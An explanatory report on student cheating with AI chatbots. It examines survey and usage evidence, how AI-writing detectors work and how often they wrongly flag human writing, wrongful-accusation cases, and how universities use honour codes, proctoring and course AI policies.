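High-school students reported about as much cheating after ChatGPT's release as before it, yet they were soon spending much less time on word problems on ALEKS. Both results can be right, because the surveys count students who cheated at least once in a month and so miss any increase in how often existing cheaters cheat. The ALEKS timings reflect that increase because every skipped problem lowers the average.

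Survey questions about AI can also miss partial use. A student who pasted eight out of 20 problems into a chatbot can truthfully answer no when asked whether she had it do a whole assignment.

The ALEKS data may also overstate how much schoolwork in general has changed. ALEKS adapts to each student, so classmates often have different problems, and copying a friend's answers is less useful than on an ordinary worksheet. Chatbots therefore gave many ALEKS users a shortcut they hadn't had. On worksheets, chatbots may only have replaced copying from friends, as Challenge Success' surveys suggest.

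Timing also explains some of the difference. The ALEKS trend implies that high-school students were spending about 18 percent less time on word problems when Chen, Lee and colleagues did their follow-up survey, compared with 31 percent less by autumn 2025. But Challenge Success' survey results were still fairly flat that autumn, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

Some students probably also lied, as many did in *Artificial Integrity*. But lying keeps the total flat only if it hides students who are new to cheating, because a student who denies using a chatbot but admits to copying homework still counts as having cheated.

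## Whether AI writing can be detected fairly

The best AI detectors now rarely flag writing done without AI. In most independent tests since 2025, they have flagged less than 1 percent of such writing, whereas the detectors in a well-known 2023 study flagged most essays by non-native English speakers. But a low error rate doesn't settle whether a particular student cheated. Detectors also flag many texts that a person wrote and a chatbot reworded, and some teachers allow that rewording. Some universities have also punished students without asking how the detector might have been wrong.

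### How detectors work

Many early detectors measured how predictable a text was. A language model goes through the text in order and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The detector takes the probability of the word the writer actually chose, and combines these probabilities into a number called perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word and n is the number of words. Suppose a passage has three words, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, each word was about as hard to guess as one of four equally likely options.

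Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity, meaning that the text is predictable, is a sign of AI. Some detectors also measure burstiness, or how much the predictability varies over the text. People who write plainly or know fewer words also produce predictable text, so detectors can mistake their writing for AI.

Other detectors are trained classifiers. Developers show a program many texts labelled as human or AI-written and adjust it until it can tell them apart, without specifying what it should look for. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors in 2026, describes Pangram as a classifier that doesn't use perplexity, while GPTZero, another commercial detector, still relies on perplexity and burstiness. Pangram's developers also use "hard-negative mining", in which they find human texts that the classifier mistakes for AI writing and train it further on those.

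Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer honest students but misses more AI text.

Text-matching software can show a teacher the source that a student copied. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that AI detectors provide no such evidence, so a teacher can't check a flag against a source. Researchers can still measure how often a detector is wrong by running it on texts written before ChatGPT.

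### What an error rate means for a student

A detector can flag a student's own writing as AI-written (a false positive) or pass AI-written text as a student's own (a false negative). The false-positive rate is the share of honest essays that get flagged. People often confuse it with the share of flagged essays that are honest, which is what a teacher needs to know when an essay is flagged. That share also depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of all essays that AI wrote.

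Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, AI wrote 200 of the essays, and a detector flags 80 percent of those. It correctly flags 160 essays and misses 40. If it also flags 1 percent of the 800 essays that students wrote themselves, eight honest students are wrongly accused, and about one accusation in 21 is wrong. If it flags 10 percent of them, 80 honest students are wrongly accused, and a third of all accusations are wrong.

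The same detector does worse when fewer students cheat, because there are more honest essays to get wrong and fewer AI-written ones to catch:

| AI-written essays, out of 1,000 | False-positive rate | Right accusations | Wrong accusations | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 percent | 160 | 8 | 5 percent |
| 200 | 10 percent | 160 | 80 | 33 percent |
| 50 | 1 percent | 40 | 9 or 10 | 19 percent |
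| 50 | 10 percent | 40 | 95 | 70 percent |

Nobody knows the real base rate. Newton's list experiment would fit anything from about 2 to 22 percent of British assignments.

The risk to an honest student also builds up over a degree. If a detector has a 1 percent false-positive rate, a student who submits ten essays has about a 10 percent chance of being falsely flagged at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰). With a 10 percent false-positive rate, that chance is 65 percent, and with a rate of one in 1,000, it is 1 percent.

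This assumes that each essay by a student has an independent chance of being wrongly flagged. If a detector is reacting to a student's style, most students will never be wrongly flagged, but a few may be flagged repeatedly. That would be less fair and would make repeated flags weaker evidence of guilt than they seem, which matters for plans like Kumar's that reserve discipline for repeat cases.

Vanderbilt University in Tennessee did a similar calculation before it switched off the detector made by Turnitin, a company whose text-matching software many universities already had. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* reports that Turnitin put its false-positive rate at about 1 percent, and that Vanderbilt had run around 75,000 papers through Turnitin's software in a year, which implied about 750 false flags. Northern Illinois University applied the same rate to ten essays by every first-year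 student in the United States and got 223,500 false flags. Any way of checking millions of essays, including a teacher's own judgement, would produce a lot of mistakes, so the error rate and what happens to a student after a flag matter more than these totals.

### The tests of 2023

Much of the distrust of detectors goes back to two studies from 2023. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, but only 5 percent of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

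Those 18 essays had lower perplexity than the rest, which supports the explanation that the detectors were penalising a limited range of words. Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, and the share flagged rose to 57 percent. This second result is harder to interpret because ChatGPT had reworded the essays, so the flags were no longer plainly wrong.

The samples were small, and most of the detectors used GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The two groups of writers also differed in more than their first language. *Style as a Confound* (2026) warns that differences in subject matter or personal habits may explain the higher scores for non-native writing. But a gap of 56 points is too large to dismiss, and a school using one of these detectors in 2023 would have accused many innocent students.

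The other study, *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023), tested 14 tools on 54 documents. Nine researchers each wrote one text in English and one in another language, which they put through a translation program. Each also generated four texts with ChatGPT, two of which were then altered. Turnitin's detector was the most accurate, classifying 76 percent of the documents correctly.

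Most of the mistakes were false negatives. GPTZero wrongly flagged three of the nine texts written in English, and no other tool flagged any of them. It also wrongly flagged six of the nine translated texts, so its false-accusation rate was 50 percent. Eight tools, including Turnitin's, made no false accusations.

Weber-Wulff and colleagues concluded that universities shouldn't use any of the tools. They had good evidence that the tools missed a lot of AI text, but 18 human texts are too few to measure how often the tools wrongly flag human writing. A detector that wrongly flags one human text in ten would still have about a 15 percent chance of flagging none of the 18.

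### Newer detectors

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran a much larger test using 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and a matching set from each of four newer language models. With the threshold set at the middle of the scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1 to 3 percent of the AI ones. Originality.ai, another commercial detector, wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the human passages. RoBERTa, an older open-source detector, flagged 95 percent of them, so it makes little sense to talk about the accuracy of AI detectors as a group.

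Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution should first decide what rate of false positives it can accept, then compare how much AI text each detector misses at that rate. When they capped false positives at 0.5 percent, they found that only Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text.

None of their passages were student essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) comes closest to testing student work. It studied applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words. Three years of these essays were almost certainly written without ChatGPT, because the last of them were due one day after its release.

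Other tests used professional writing. Epoch AI took passages by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used a mixture that included Wikipedia pages and Reddit posts, and Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, used magazine and newspaper articles. These are the shares of human texts that the two most-tested detectors wrongly flagged:

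| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages | 0 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Isley and colleagues | Three years of application essays | 0 to 0.1 percent | 0.1 to 0.3 percent |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts | 0 percent | 0 percent |
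| Russell and colleagues | 150 articles | 2 percent | 0.7 percent |

A detector that makes no errors in a test can still make them on other texts. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in n texts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/n, which is 0.6 percent for Epoch AI's 495 passages and 0.15 percent for Jabarian and Imas' 1,992. Pangram advertises an error rate of one in 10,000. The blogger Wheeler (2026), in *pangram is good*, found one error in his own sample of 800 texts, but that would happen about 8 percent of the time even if Pangram's figure were right.

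Isley and colleagues' data also show how errors add up over several essays. GPTZero wrongly flagged about 0.3 percent of the essays from 2022, and 1.4 percent of that year's applicants had at least one essay flagged. If errors were independent, an applicant with five essays would have about a 1.5 percent chance of at least one false flag, so the errors seem to have been spread across applicants rather than concentrated on a few. This is mildly reassuring, though the numbers are small and rounded.

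The low rates in the same study count only a verdict of "AI" (and for GPTZero only one with high confidence). Both detectors can also return "mixed", meaning part human and part AI. If that counts as a flag too, Pangram wrongly flagged nearly 12 percent of the applicants from 2022. Isley and colleagues also removed headers, formatting and the text of the question from the essays before the main test. This changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to something else. A teacher who uploads a whole file, question included, may therefore get a less reliable answer than these studies suggest.

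### Vendors and critics

In *Yes, AI detection can be accurate*, Pangram complains that universities came to see detection as impossible or even "snake oil" and argues that the technology has since improved. Recent tests support the company on the narrow question of whether a detector can tell human writing untouched by AI from unedited chatbot output.

Vendors' own figures are less useful. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) put Originality.ai's false-positive rate at 9.24 percent. Jabarian and Imas later found a rate of 0.1 percent, and Epoch AI found 4 percent, with 16 of the 19 errors in fiction. The tests used different versions of the detector, so Pangram may not have been unfair to its rival, but a university can't assume that a rate measured on one kind of writing will hold for another.

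Critics often rely on older evidence. Both Do and Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students*, a July 2026 opinion piece on HEPI's website, use Liang and colleagues' 61 percent figure. The seven detectors in that study didn't include Turnitin's, which is central to the British cases Aformeziem describes. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) says that machines can't reliably detect AI text and that detectors "cannot be verified". A single flag can't be verified, but researchers can and do verify detectors' error rates.

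The critics' better argument is that the good results may not apply to the detector a university uses. None of the recent tests in the table included Turnitin. The evidence on Turnitin here consists of its own estimate of a 1 percent false-positive rate and the 18 human texts in Weber-Wulff and colleagues' study. A study of 160 genuine student assignments, cited by Do, found no false positives, but Do concludes that there is no universal accuracy figure. Do's advice that a university should publish the false-positive rate it assumes and compare it with the number of papers it checks seems right.

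### Who gets wrongly flagged

Turnitin responded to Liang and colleagues by testing its own detector. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, the company found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, which is below its recommended minimum length. This is plausible because short texts give any detector less evidence, but the result comes from the company itself.

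In an independent study, Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. The bias that Liang and colleagues measured may be much smaller in at least some newer detectors. However, applicants to a competitive master's programme in English probably write the language well, so the result may not apply to a 15-year-old who arrived in the country last year.

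There is less evidence about other groups. Northern Illinois University tells its instructors that detectors are more likely to wrongly flag neurodiverse students, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* calls the evidence about autistic writers anecdotal. The university also cites a Common Sense Media report that teachers are more likely to accuse Black students of AI plagiarism. Switching off the software wouldn't necessarily fix that, because the finding is about teachers.

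### Writing that AI has edited

All these tests compare human text with AI text, but much student writing is now a mixture. Karr and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the rewritten abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80 percent of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent, respectively. A student who wrote her own essay and asked a chatbot to polish it could easily be flagged too.

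Karr and colleagues call this a light edit and argue that detectors penalize acceptable help. But they asked Gemini for a rewrite with at least some changes and didn't limit it to correcting grammar, so in many cases the detector may have been right that AI had produced the wording. A teacher usually wants to know who did the thinking, which a detector score can't show. A flag on a polished essay points to a real breach only if the course bans AI rewording as well as AI drafting. The same problem arose for the Carnegie Mellon student whose translation program had changed his wording.

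Pangram also flagged 15 percent of the recent abstracts that Karr and colleagues had not altered, and GPTZero flagged 9 percent. Pangram's rate was 2 percent in chemistry and 27 percent in theology. Karr and colleagues warn that detectors treat academic fields unevenly, which is possible, but neither detector flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in any field. A simpler explanation is that a larger share of theologians than chemists now use AI to write their abstracts.

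Rewriting tools that disguise AI text lower detection rates. In a test by Karr and colleagues, the rate fell to under 4 percent. Detectors are therefore most likely to catch students who don't try to hide their use of AI, including those who didn't think they were doing anything wrong. For the same reason, a clean result can't show that a student wrote an essay.

### What teachers can spot

Teachers often miss AI writing when they judge it without software, though many think they can recognise it. Scarfe and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted AI-written answers to five undergraduate take-home exams at the University of Reading in England. Markers failed to notice 94 percent of them, and on average the AI answers scored half a grade boundary higher than the students' own, according to the University of Sydney's summary. The same summary describes a 2024 study by Fleckenstein and colleagues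 in which experienced teachers identified only 38 percent of AI-written texts and were overconfident in their judgements.

Russell and colleagues found that some people are far better than others at detecting AI writing. They hired nine readers to judge articles, half of which a chatbot had written. The four who rarely or never used chatbots for writing did little better than chance. They caught 57 percent of the AI articles but also flagged 52 percent of the human ones, and they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. The five who often used chatbots for writing caught 93 percent of the AI articles in the first round and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the human ones. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once.

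They had no special training, but they had learned which words chatbots overuse, and they noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic conclusions. The others tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also thought correct grammar suggested a human writer, although people make more mistakes than chatbots.

A teacher who uses ChatGPT every day may not do as well. The near-perfect result came from five people voting together, and individuals were less reliable. In one round, one of the five wrongly flagged 30 percent of the human articles as AI-written. Another caught hardly any of the articles by a newer model. Also, professional journalists wrote the human articles, and their prose is probably easier to distinguish from a chatbot's than a first-year student's would be.

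The Reading markers also had a harder job. They were grading exams and didn't know that a test was under way, while Russell and colleagues' readers knew that they were looking for AI and had to explain each decision. Some markers may have had suspicions that they didn't report.

University staff who know what to look for seem to fall in between. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely it was that AI had written each of 100 essays. Given a random pair of essays, one by AI and one by a human, the officers would have rated the AI essay as more suspicious about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Of the essays they thought were more likely AI than human, GPTZero classified about a third as human. That is accurate enough to justify a second look at an essay, but not nearly enough to justify punishing anyone.

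### Recorded cases and wrongful accusations

Universities record far fewer cases than student surveys suggest. The Guardian collected figures from British universities and reported in June 2025 that they had recorded almost 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24. That was 5.1 for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 a year earlier. More than a quarter of the universities that replied weren't yet recording AI cases separately, so some of the rise may come from better records.

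In Newton's survey, which covered roughly the same period, 89 in every 1,000 British students openly said they had cheated with AI, about 17 times the recorded rate. Similarly, nearly all the Harvard seniors who broke AI rules said they hadn't been caught.

Australia's ABC reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them involving AI. The university said the figures were substantially overstated, but that it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation. The dismissal rate isn't an exact measure of false accusations, because an investigation can clear a student who cheated or penalize one who didn't. Still, if even half of the students whose cases were dismissed had done nothing wrong, the university put hundreds of innocent students through an investigation. Accused students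 described withheld grades, failed subjects and emotional harm, according to the University of Sydney's summary of the ABC's reporting and a Sydney Morning Herald story.

Some of the clearest evidence about how universities handle these cases comes from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombudsman for students in England and Wales. In July 2025 it published summaries of four complaints about AI accusations, which Aformeziem describes. It upheld or partly upheld three of them:

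- A student whose first language wasn't English told a misconduct panel that they had used Google to find synonyms. The panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. The university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.
- A university didn't show an international student the evidence before the hearing, and dismissed the student's use of the writing assistant Grammarly without explanation.
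- A university penalised a student with autism, then cleared the student when it reconsidered the case. The same software had flagged an earlier piece of the student's work, which also turned out to be human-written.

Four published cases can't show how often this happens, and a successful complaint about procedure doesn't mean the student was innocent. But a more accurate detector wouldn't have stopped a panel from misreading a remark about synonyms or withholding its evidence.

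The University of Sydney's standard of proof in misconduct cases is the balance of probabilities, which means that a breach only has to be more likely than not. In the example with 50 AI-written essays in 1,000 and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, 81 percent of flagged essays are AI-written. A panel could therefore meet the standard in every case by relying on the score alone, but it would punish about one innocent student for every four guilty ones. Sydney avoids this by refusing to treat detector scores as credible evidence, and it says that students shouldn't have to prove their innocence.

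### Switching detectors off

Several universities have stopped using AI detection. UCLA and UC San Diego did so in 2024, according to Aformeziem. The University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using Turnitin's AI detection in September 2025, citing unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusations, and Curtin University in Australia did the same in January 2026. The University of Sydney never gave its teachers access to a detector. Aformeziem wants British universities to stop using detector scores as their main evidence until the tools have been independently validated.

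This is a reasonable demand to make of a detector that nobody outside the company has tested properly. But switching off a good detector may not make accusations fairer. Teachers will still have suspicions, and most teachers' suspicions are probably wrong more often than Pangram's flags. When a teacher acts on a suspicion by lowering a mark, the student never gets a hearing. The University of Sydney cites research by Kofinas and colleagues (2025) in which markers who suspected AI downgraded some genuine student work for being "too perfect".

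The case for switching detectors off is stronger where a university allows AI in unsupervised work, as Sydney now does, because a teacher can't tell from a detector's flag whether a student broke a rule.

Kumar's plan to run essays through Pangram looks better after the recent tests than it would have in 2023. But it would need a clear rule about editing with AI, and evidence other than repeated flags before students were disciplined.

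### Two court cases

U.S. courts have begun to rule on these disputes, and two of the best-known cases had opposite outcomes. A New York state judge ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of a student it had disciplined after Turnitin flagged his essay as AI-written. The judge found that the university's decision had no valid basis.

The parents of a student at Hingham High School in Massachusetts sued after the school punished him for using AI in a history project. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal judge refused to make the school change the student's grade while the case went on, because he thought the family was unlikely to win. After Turnitin flagged the work, the teacher checked the document's revision history, which showed that the student had spent about 52 minutes in it, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The project also cited books that didn't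 exist.

The Hingham ruling was preliminary and the Adelphi ruling came from a state trial court, so neither binds courts elsewhere. They do suggest that a school defending a decision needs evidence a judge can understand without knowing how a detector works, such as a record showing only 52 minutes of work on an assignment and a citation to a book that doesn't exist.

### Drafts, version histories and conversations

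Karr and colleagues, Do and Aformeziem all want universities to rely more on process evidence, which shows how a student produced a piece of work. Examples are notes, drafts, a document's version history, and a conversation in which the student explains the argument. An honest student accused of using AI can use this evidence to respond, for instance by showing earlier attempts saved in the document, but has no similar way to respond to a detector's score.

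A record of drafts works less well as proof of guilt. A student may write by hand and type up the result in an hour, or draft in one program and paste the text into another. The University of Sydney puts the burden of proof on itself, not on the student. It says that a lack of drafts can't count as a sign of guilt, and that teachers who want drafts must ask for them in the assignment instructions. It also warns that common AI tools can generate drafts and revision histories, so even an impressive record isn't conclusive.

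A conversation with a student about her essay shows whether she understands it, but a student who has carefully studied a chatbot's essay may understand it quite well. A nervous student, or one who speaks English as a second language, may explain her own work badly. A teacher can allow for this by talking to the student soon after she hands in the essay and asking about particular choices, such as why she used one source and left out another.

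Charles Knight, commenting on Aformeziem's article, called the take-home essay the "massproduced hamburger of assessment" and argued that universities avoid replacing it because of the cost. Aformeziem conceded that every credible alternative to it takes more staff time per student. Talking to each of 200 students for ten minutes, for example, takes more than 33 hours. Talking to only ten students whose essays have raised a concern takes less than two hours, but the teacher still relies on a detector or a hunch to choose them.

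## What honour codes, course rules and disclosure achieve

A pledge or a paragraph in a syllabus takes almost no staff time, whereas talking to every student about an essay takes a lot. But pledges and rules rely on students to follow them when nobody is checking. Many students say they do, and they seem less tempted to break a rule when the teacher gives them a good reason for the work. Honour codes also rely on students to report each other, which very few do. And a student who declares her AI use can end up worse off than one who keeps quiet.

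### Pledging, reporting and judging

In a full honour code, students pledge not to cheat and accept a duty to report anyone who does, and a committee of students judges the cases. At Princeton, students write on every exam paper that they "have not violated the Honor Code during this examination." The pledge reminds students of their promise when they might break it. The duty to report means that any classmate who sees them cheat might report them, and student judges make it harder to dismiss the rules as imposed by the administration.

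Research from before ChatGPT generally favoured honour codes. Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed students at American colleges with and without codes. Students at colleges with codes admitted to less cheating, but how much students thought their classmates cheated was a better predictor than whether their college had a code.

Colleges choose whether to have an honour code, and those that do are often small and residential, so their students might have cheated less even without one. Students who have pledged not to cheat may also be less willing to admit in a survey that they did.

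Weiner (2020), in *Using an Honor Code as a Moral Reminder*, cited research that found less cheating at schools committed to honour codes. Weiner recommended a pledge as a quick measure just before the autumn 2020 finals, and left the question of wider commitment for later. A college that only adds a pledge to its exam papers does much less than the schools in that research. Serrano's students at Brown had signed an honour code, but many still cheated on his take-home exam.

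### Why students rarely report each other

In a 2025 survey of 501 graduating seniors by Princeton's student newspaper, 45 percent (more than 220 students) knew of a violation they had chosen not to report, and 0.4 percent (about two students) had reported one, according to AACRAO. Princeton's deans blamed the failure to report on phones that classmates can't easily see and on fear of exposure on social media.

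Students were already reluctant to report each other before ChatGPT. At Stanford, only two of 720 reports of violations between 2018 and 2020 came from students, a professor said in a 2023 faculty debate (*Faculty Senate approves changes to Honor Code, Judicial Charter*). Debra Satz, a Stanford dean, said that she didn't blame students and that "asking students to tell on other students is not a successful plan." Princeton's chaplain was calling for a revival of the honour code as early as 1995 (Strasburger, *Honoring Honor*). AI probably made this weakness worse by giving students more cheating to report and making it harder to see.

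Tricia Bertram Gallant, who runs the academic integrity office at UC San Diego, told Inside Higher Ed that the duty is also unfair because students have to resist temptation themselves and watch everyone else while trying to concentrate on their own exam.

Severe penalties may discourage reporting as well. Expulsion was long the only punishment at the University of Virginia, which expelled a student in 1971 for stealing cans of Coke from an open vending machine, according to WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*. Virginia introduced a range of penalties in July 2023, and reports have risen every committee term since, reaching 101 in 2025–26 (The Cavalier Daily, 2026). People may be more willing to report a student who won't necessarily be expelled, but chatbots spread over the same years, so more cheating could also explain the rise.

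A rise in honour code cases at Williams College in Massachusetts is similarly hard to interpret. Its academic integrity committee received 55 reports of violations in autumn 2025, compared with 25 violations in each of the two previous full years. The Williams Record's *Honor code violations increase sharply following changes to Committee on Academic Integrity* attributes the rise mainly to AI. But as the headline suggests, the college had also changed the committee, which could have affected how many cases reached it.

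### The one rule that Princeton changed

On 11 May 2026, Princeton's faculty voted to have teaching staff supervise every in-class exam, starting on 1 July. The vote changed one of the faculty's own rules, which had said that "there shall be no proctorial supervision of examinations." The honour system remains, although some alumni mourned it as if the university had abolished it.

According to the memos by Jarrett and Gordin, students still write the pledge and remain bound by the code, and the student-run Honor Committee still judges suspected cheating in exams. The committee's constitution had never mentioned supervision. Proctors watch without interfering, report what they see to the committee, and may have to testify. The committee weighs their testimony by the same standards as any other witness's.

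The old rules already required a proctor in one case, when a student took an in-class exam away from her classmates, because nobody else was there to report her. The faculty had therefore accepted that a pledge wasn't enough without potential witnesses. An alumnus writes in First Things' *The End of Princeton’s Honor* that he once took his exams abroad, timed himself and faxed back the answers, so this exception may be fairly recent or the university may not always have enforced it.

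The Honor Committee also never dealt with papers, problem sets and take-home exams, the work most exposed to chatbots. A separate committee of faculty and students handles suspected cheating on them. Proctoring doesn't address cheating on that work, which may be growing. In the 2025 senior survey, 28 percent said they had used ChatGPT on an assignment that specifically prohibited it, more than double the share a year earlier. Princeton's teachers have responded partly by moving many take-home exams into the classroom, which left more of the university's assessment dependent on students watching each other.

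### Whether trust was the point

Nearly 45 percent of students opposed proctoring in the survey that Bonette reports, and many opponents think the university should trust its students even if some cheat. Frank Strasburger, the former chaplain, argued in The Daily Princetonian's *Can honor survive the 21st century?* (2026) that the real issue was what kind of community students were willing to live in. One alumnus remembered a small surge of pride each time he signed the pledge. A letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly said that policing demeans students and wastes faculty time.

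These critics are right that something is lost, because a student who would never cheat can no longer show it by behaving well in an unsupervised exam room. But the old system relied on more than trust, since it required students to inform on each other. Peter Turchi, an alumnus who opposed the change, conceded that students had effectively been the proctors. Once they stopped reporting, honest students had to trust classmates they often knew were cheating.

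Bertram Gallant called supervision a "gift" to students, who can concentrate on the exam and leave security to someone else. Randolph College in Virginia lets students choose a proctored room, and a professor there said that many like it because nobody can accuse them of cheating afterwards.

It is too early to say whether proctors have reduced cheating at Princeton. The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) appeared on 29 September, only weeks into the first supervised term, so its figures can't show the effect. The Honor Committee handled about 60 cases in the year before the change, a noticeable increase, but its former chair suspected that many more never reached it, according to Entrepreneur. Proctors may report cheating that students used to ignore, so the next report could show more cases even if cheating has fallen. Asking each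 graduating class whether they cheated in exams would be a better test.

### Stanford leaves it to instructors

Stanford's honour code used to prohibit proctoring. In 2023, a committee proposed a multi-year study of supervised exams, but the undergraduate senate voted against it. Its representative said the faculty should trust students and that the proposal lacked details. The Faculty Senate then voted to allow proctoring unless the students changed their minds, a step some university leaders called the "nuclear option." A pilot followed, and in spring 2026 the Faculty Senate voted to allow supervised exams.

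Since 1 September 2026, all Stanford instructors have been allowed, but not required, to proctor in-person exams, so a student may have a proctor in one exam and not in the next. The university recommends that all sections of a course follow the same practice, and suggests syllabus wording to warn students about proctoring.

The Stanford approach allows for differences between courses, but each instructor has to make the awkward decision of whether to trust a particular class. Princeton avoids this by supervising everyone. Many Stanford students had worried that proctors would make the campus more hostile and, because of unconscious bias, would watch Black and brown students too closely. Middlebury College in Vermont has been even more cautious about proctoring. Its economics department decided in 2014 to proctor exams, but a proposal to extend this to the whole college failed in December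 2025.

### How many rules one student meets

Individual instructors mostly set the rules on using AI for homework and essays. LaFrance (2026), in *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found that America's flagship public universities usually leave decisions about AI in teaching to individual courses.

Chirikov used a language model to read 31,692 syllabuses from 2021 to 2025 at a large public university in Texas. According to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026), the strict rules that followed ChatGPT's release have eased in every field except the arts and humanities. The share of syllabuses that told students to attribute their AI use rose from 1 percent in early 2023 to 29 percent by the end of 2025. Chirikov suggests that bans tend not to last because they are hard to enforce.

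Instructors now often set different rules for different tasks. Among policies that mention drafting or revising, 79 percent ban using AI for it. Only 17 percent of those that mention editing or proofreading do the same. A student who asks a chatbot to improve a clumsy paragraph could easily break the rules by mistake, because she may think of it as editing while her instructor thinks of it as revising.

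Rules also vary a lot from course to course. The University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey* asked 1,611 students, nearly all of them undergraduates, which kinds of AI policy they had met:

| Policy | Share of students who had met it |
|---|---|
| No AI for any purpose | 61 percent |
| Students must disclose any use | 61 percent |
| AI allowed for some processes but not whole assignments | 47 percent |
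| AI allowed only on some assignments | 41 percent |
| AI allowed only for work students don't hand in | 31 percent |
| No policy | 25 percent |
| An unclear policy | 20 percent |
| AI allowed for all purposes | 18 percent |

The percentages add up to 304, so the average student had encountered about three of these. Instructors volunteered to pass the survey on to their classes, so the sample wasn't representative, but the variety is unlikely to be unique to Michigan. *When Can AI be Used Anyway?*, a study of 169 engineering instructors at 18 universities, warns that policies differ even between sections of the same course.

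If a syllabus doesn't mention AI, whether students may use it depends on the institution. *Silent on Code?* (2026) compared guidance at 13 Canadian polytechnics and 14 research universities. Eight of the polytechnics and four of the universities, including Toronto and British Columbia, state that students may not use AI unless the instructor permits it. But McGill tells people not to assume any default.

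Some of this variety makes sense, because beginners need practice that experienced programmers can skip. Of the computing instructors interviewed for *Editrail* (2026), eight banned AI in introductory courses and 12 allowed it under conditions, while advanced courses generally let students use it if they disclosed it. But students can only follow that reasoning if someone explains it. The University of British Columbia's *Navigating AI in the Classroom* surveyed 480 students taking arts courses there and found that 78 percent of courses had a written AI policy, but only 54 percent explained the reason for it. Some students were afraid to ask about the rules in case they seemed to be looking for loopholes.

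### The same code, judged in two countries

Students can disagree about what is acceptable even when their universities have the same policy. Suppose Alice, a student in an introductory programming course, can't fix a bug. She pastes her code into a chatbot, asks for a working version, and copies the result into her assignment.

In *Did Alice Do Wrong?* (2025), Harrington, Zlotnikova and colleagues put this and seven similar scenarios to 262 students at the University of Toronto Scarborough and 48 at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea. The Canadian students were more likely to say that Alice had behaved unethically and broken the rules. Across all eight scenarios, the average rating for "unethical" was 2.6 out of 5 in Canada and 1.8 in South Korea (3 was neutral). The two groups differed clearly on every question except whether it was unethical for her to read a chatbot's code, close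 the window and write her own. Students' judgements depended most on how much AI-generated code she kept.

Harrington and colleagues describe the two universities' rules as functionally identical. Both let instructors decide how to handle AI, so students had no university-wide rule to consult when asked whether Alice had broken a rule. They may have relied on what their own instructors had told them, or on habit.

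The researchers offer national culture as an explanation, but comparing one university in each country can't establish that. The students were also taking different courses. The Canadians were in an introductory programming class for students from other subjects, while the Koreans were taking data science courses, including one on the field's ethical and social impact. Some of the research that Harrington and colleagues cite also suggests the opposite. It found that people in cultures that are uncomfortable with uncertainty, such as South Korea's, are more likely to see AI use as dishonest.

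### How students justify breaking a rule

Confusion explains only some rule-breaking. Kim, Toyama and colleagues (2026), in *It's OK Because*, interviewed 20 undergraduates from 12 American universities about essays they had written with AI, and went through the students' chat logs with them. They found that a rule can lose its force at several points between the instructor and the essay:

1. The instructor has an idea of what students should do.
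2. The syllabus may not express it fully. One course allowed AI for generating ideas, and a student took this as permission to paste in AI-written text.
3. Students may misunderstand the syllabus or confuse it with another course's.
4. Students who understand the rule may prefer their own. Some thought a complete ban was unrealistic and followed a standard that made more sense to them.
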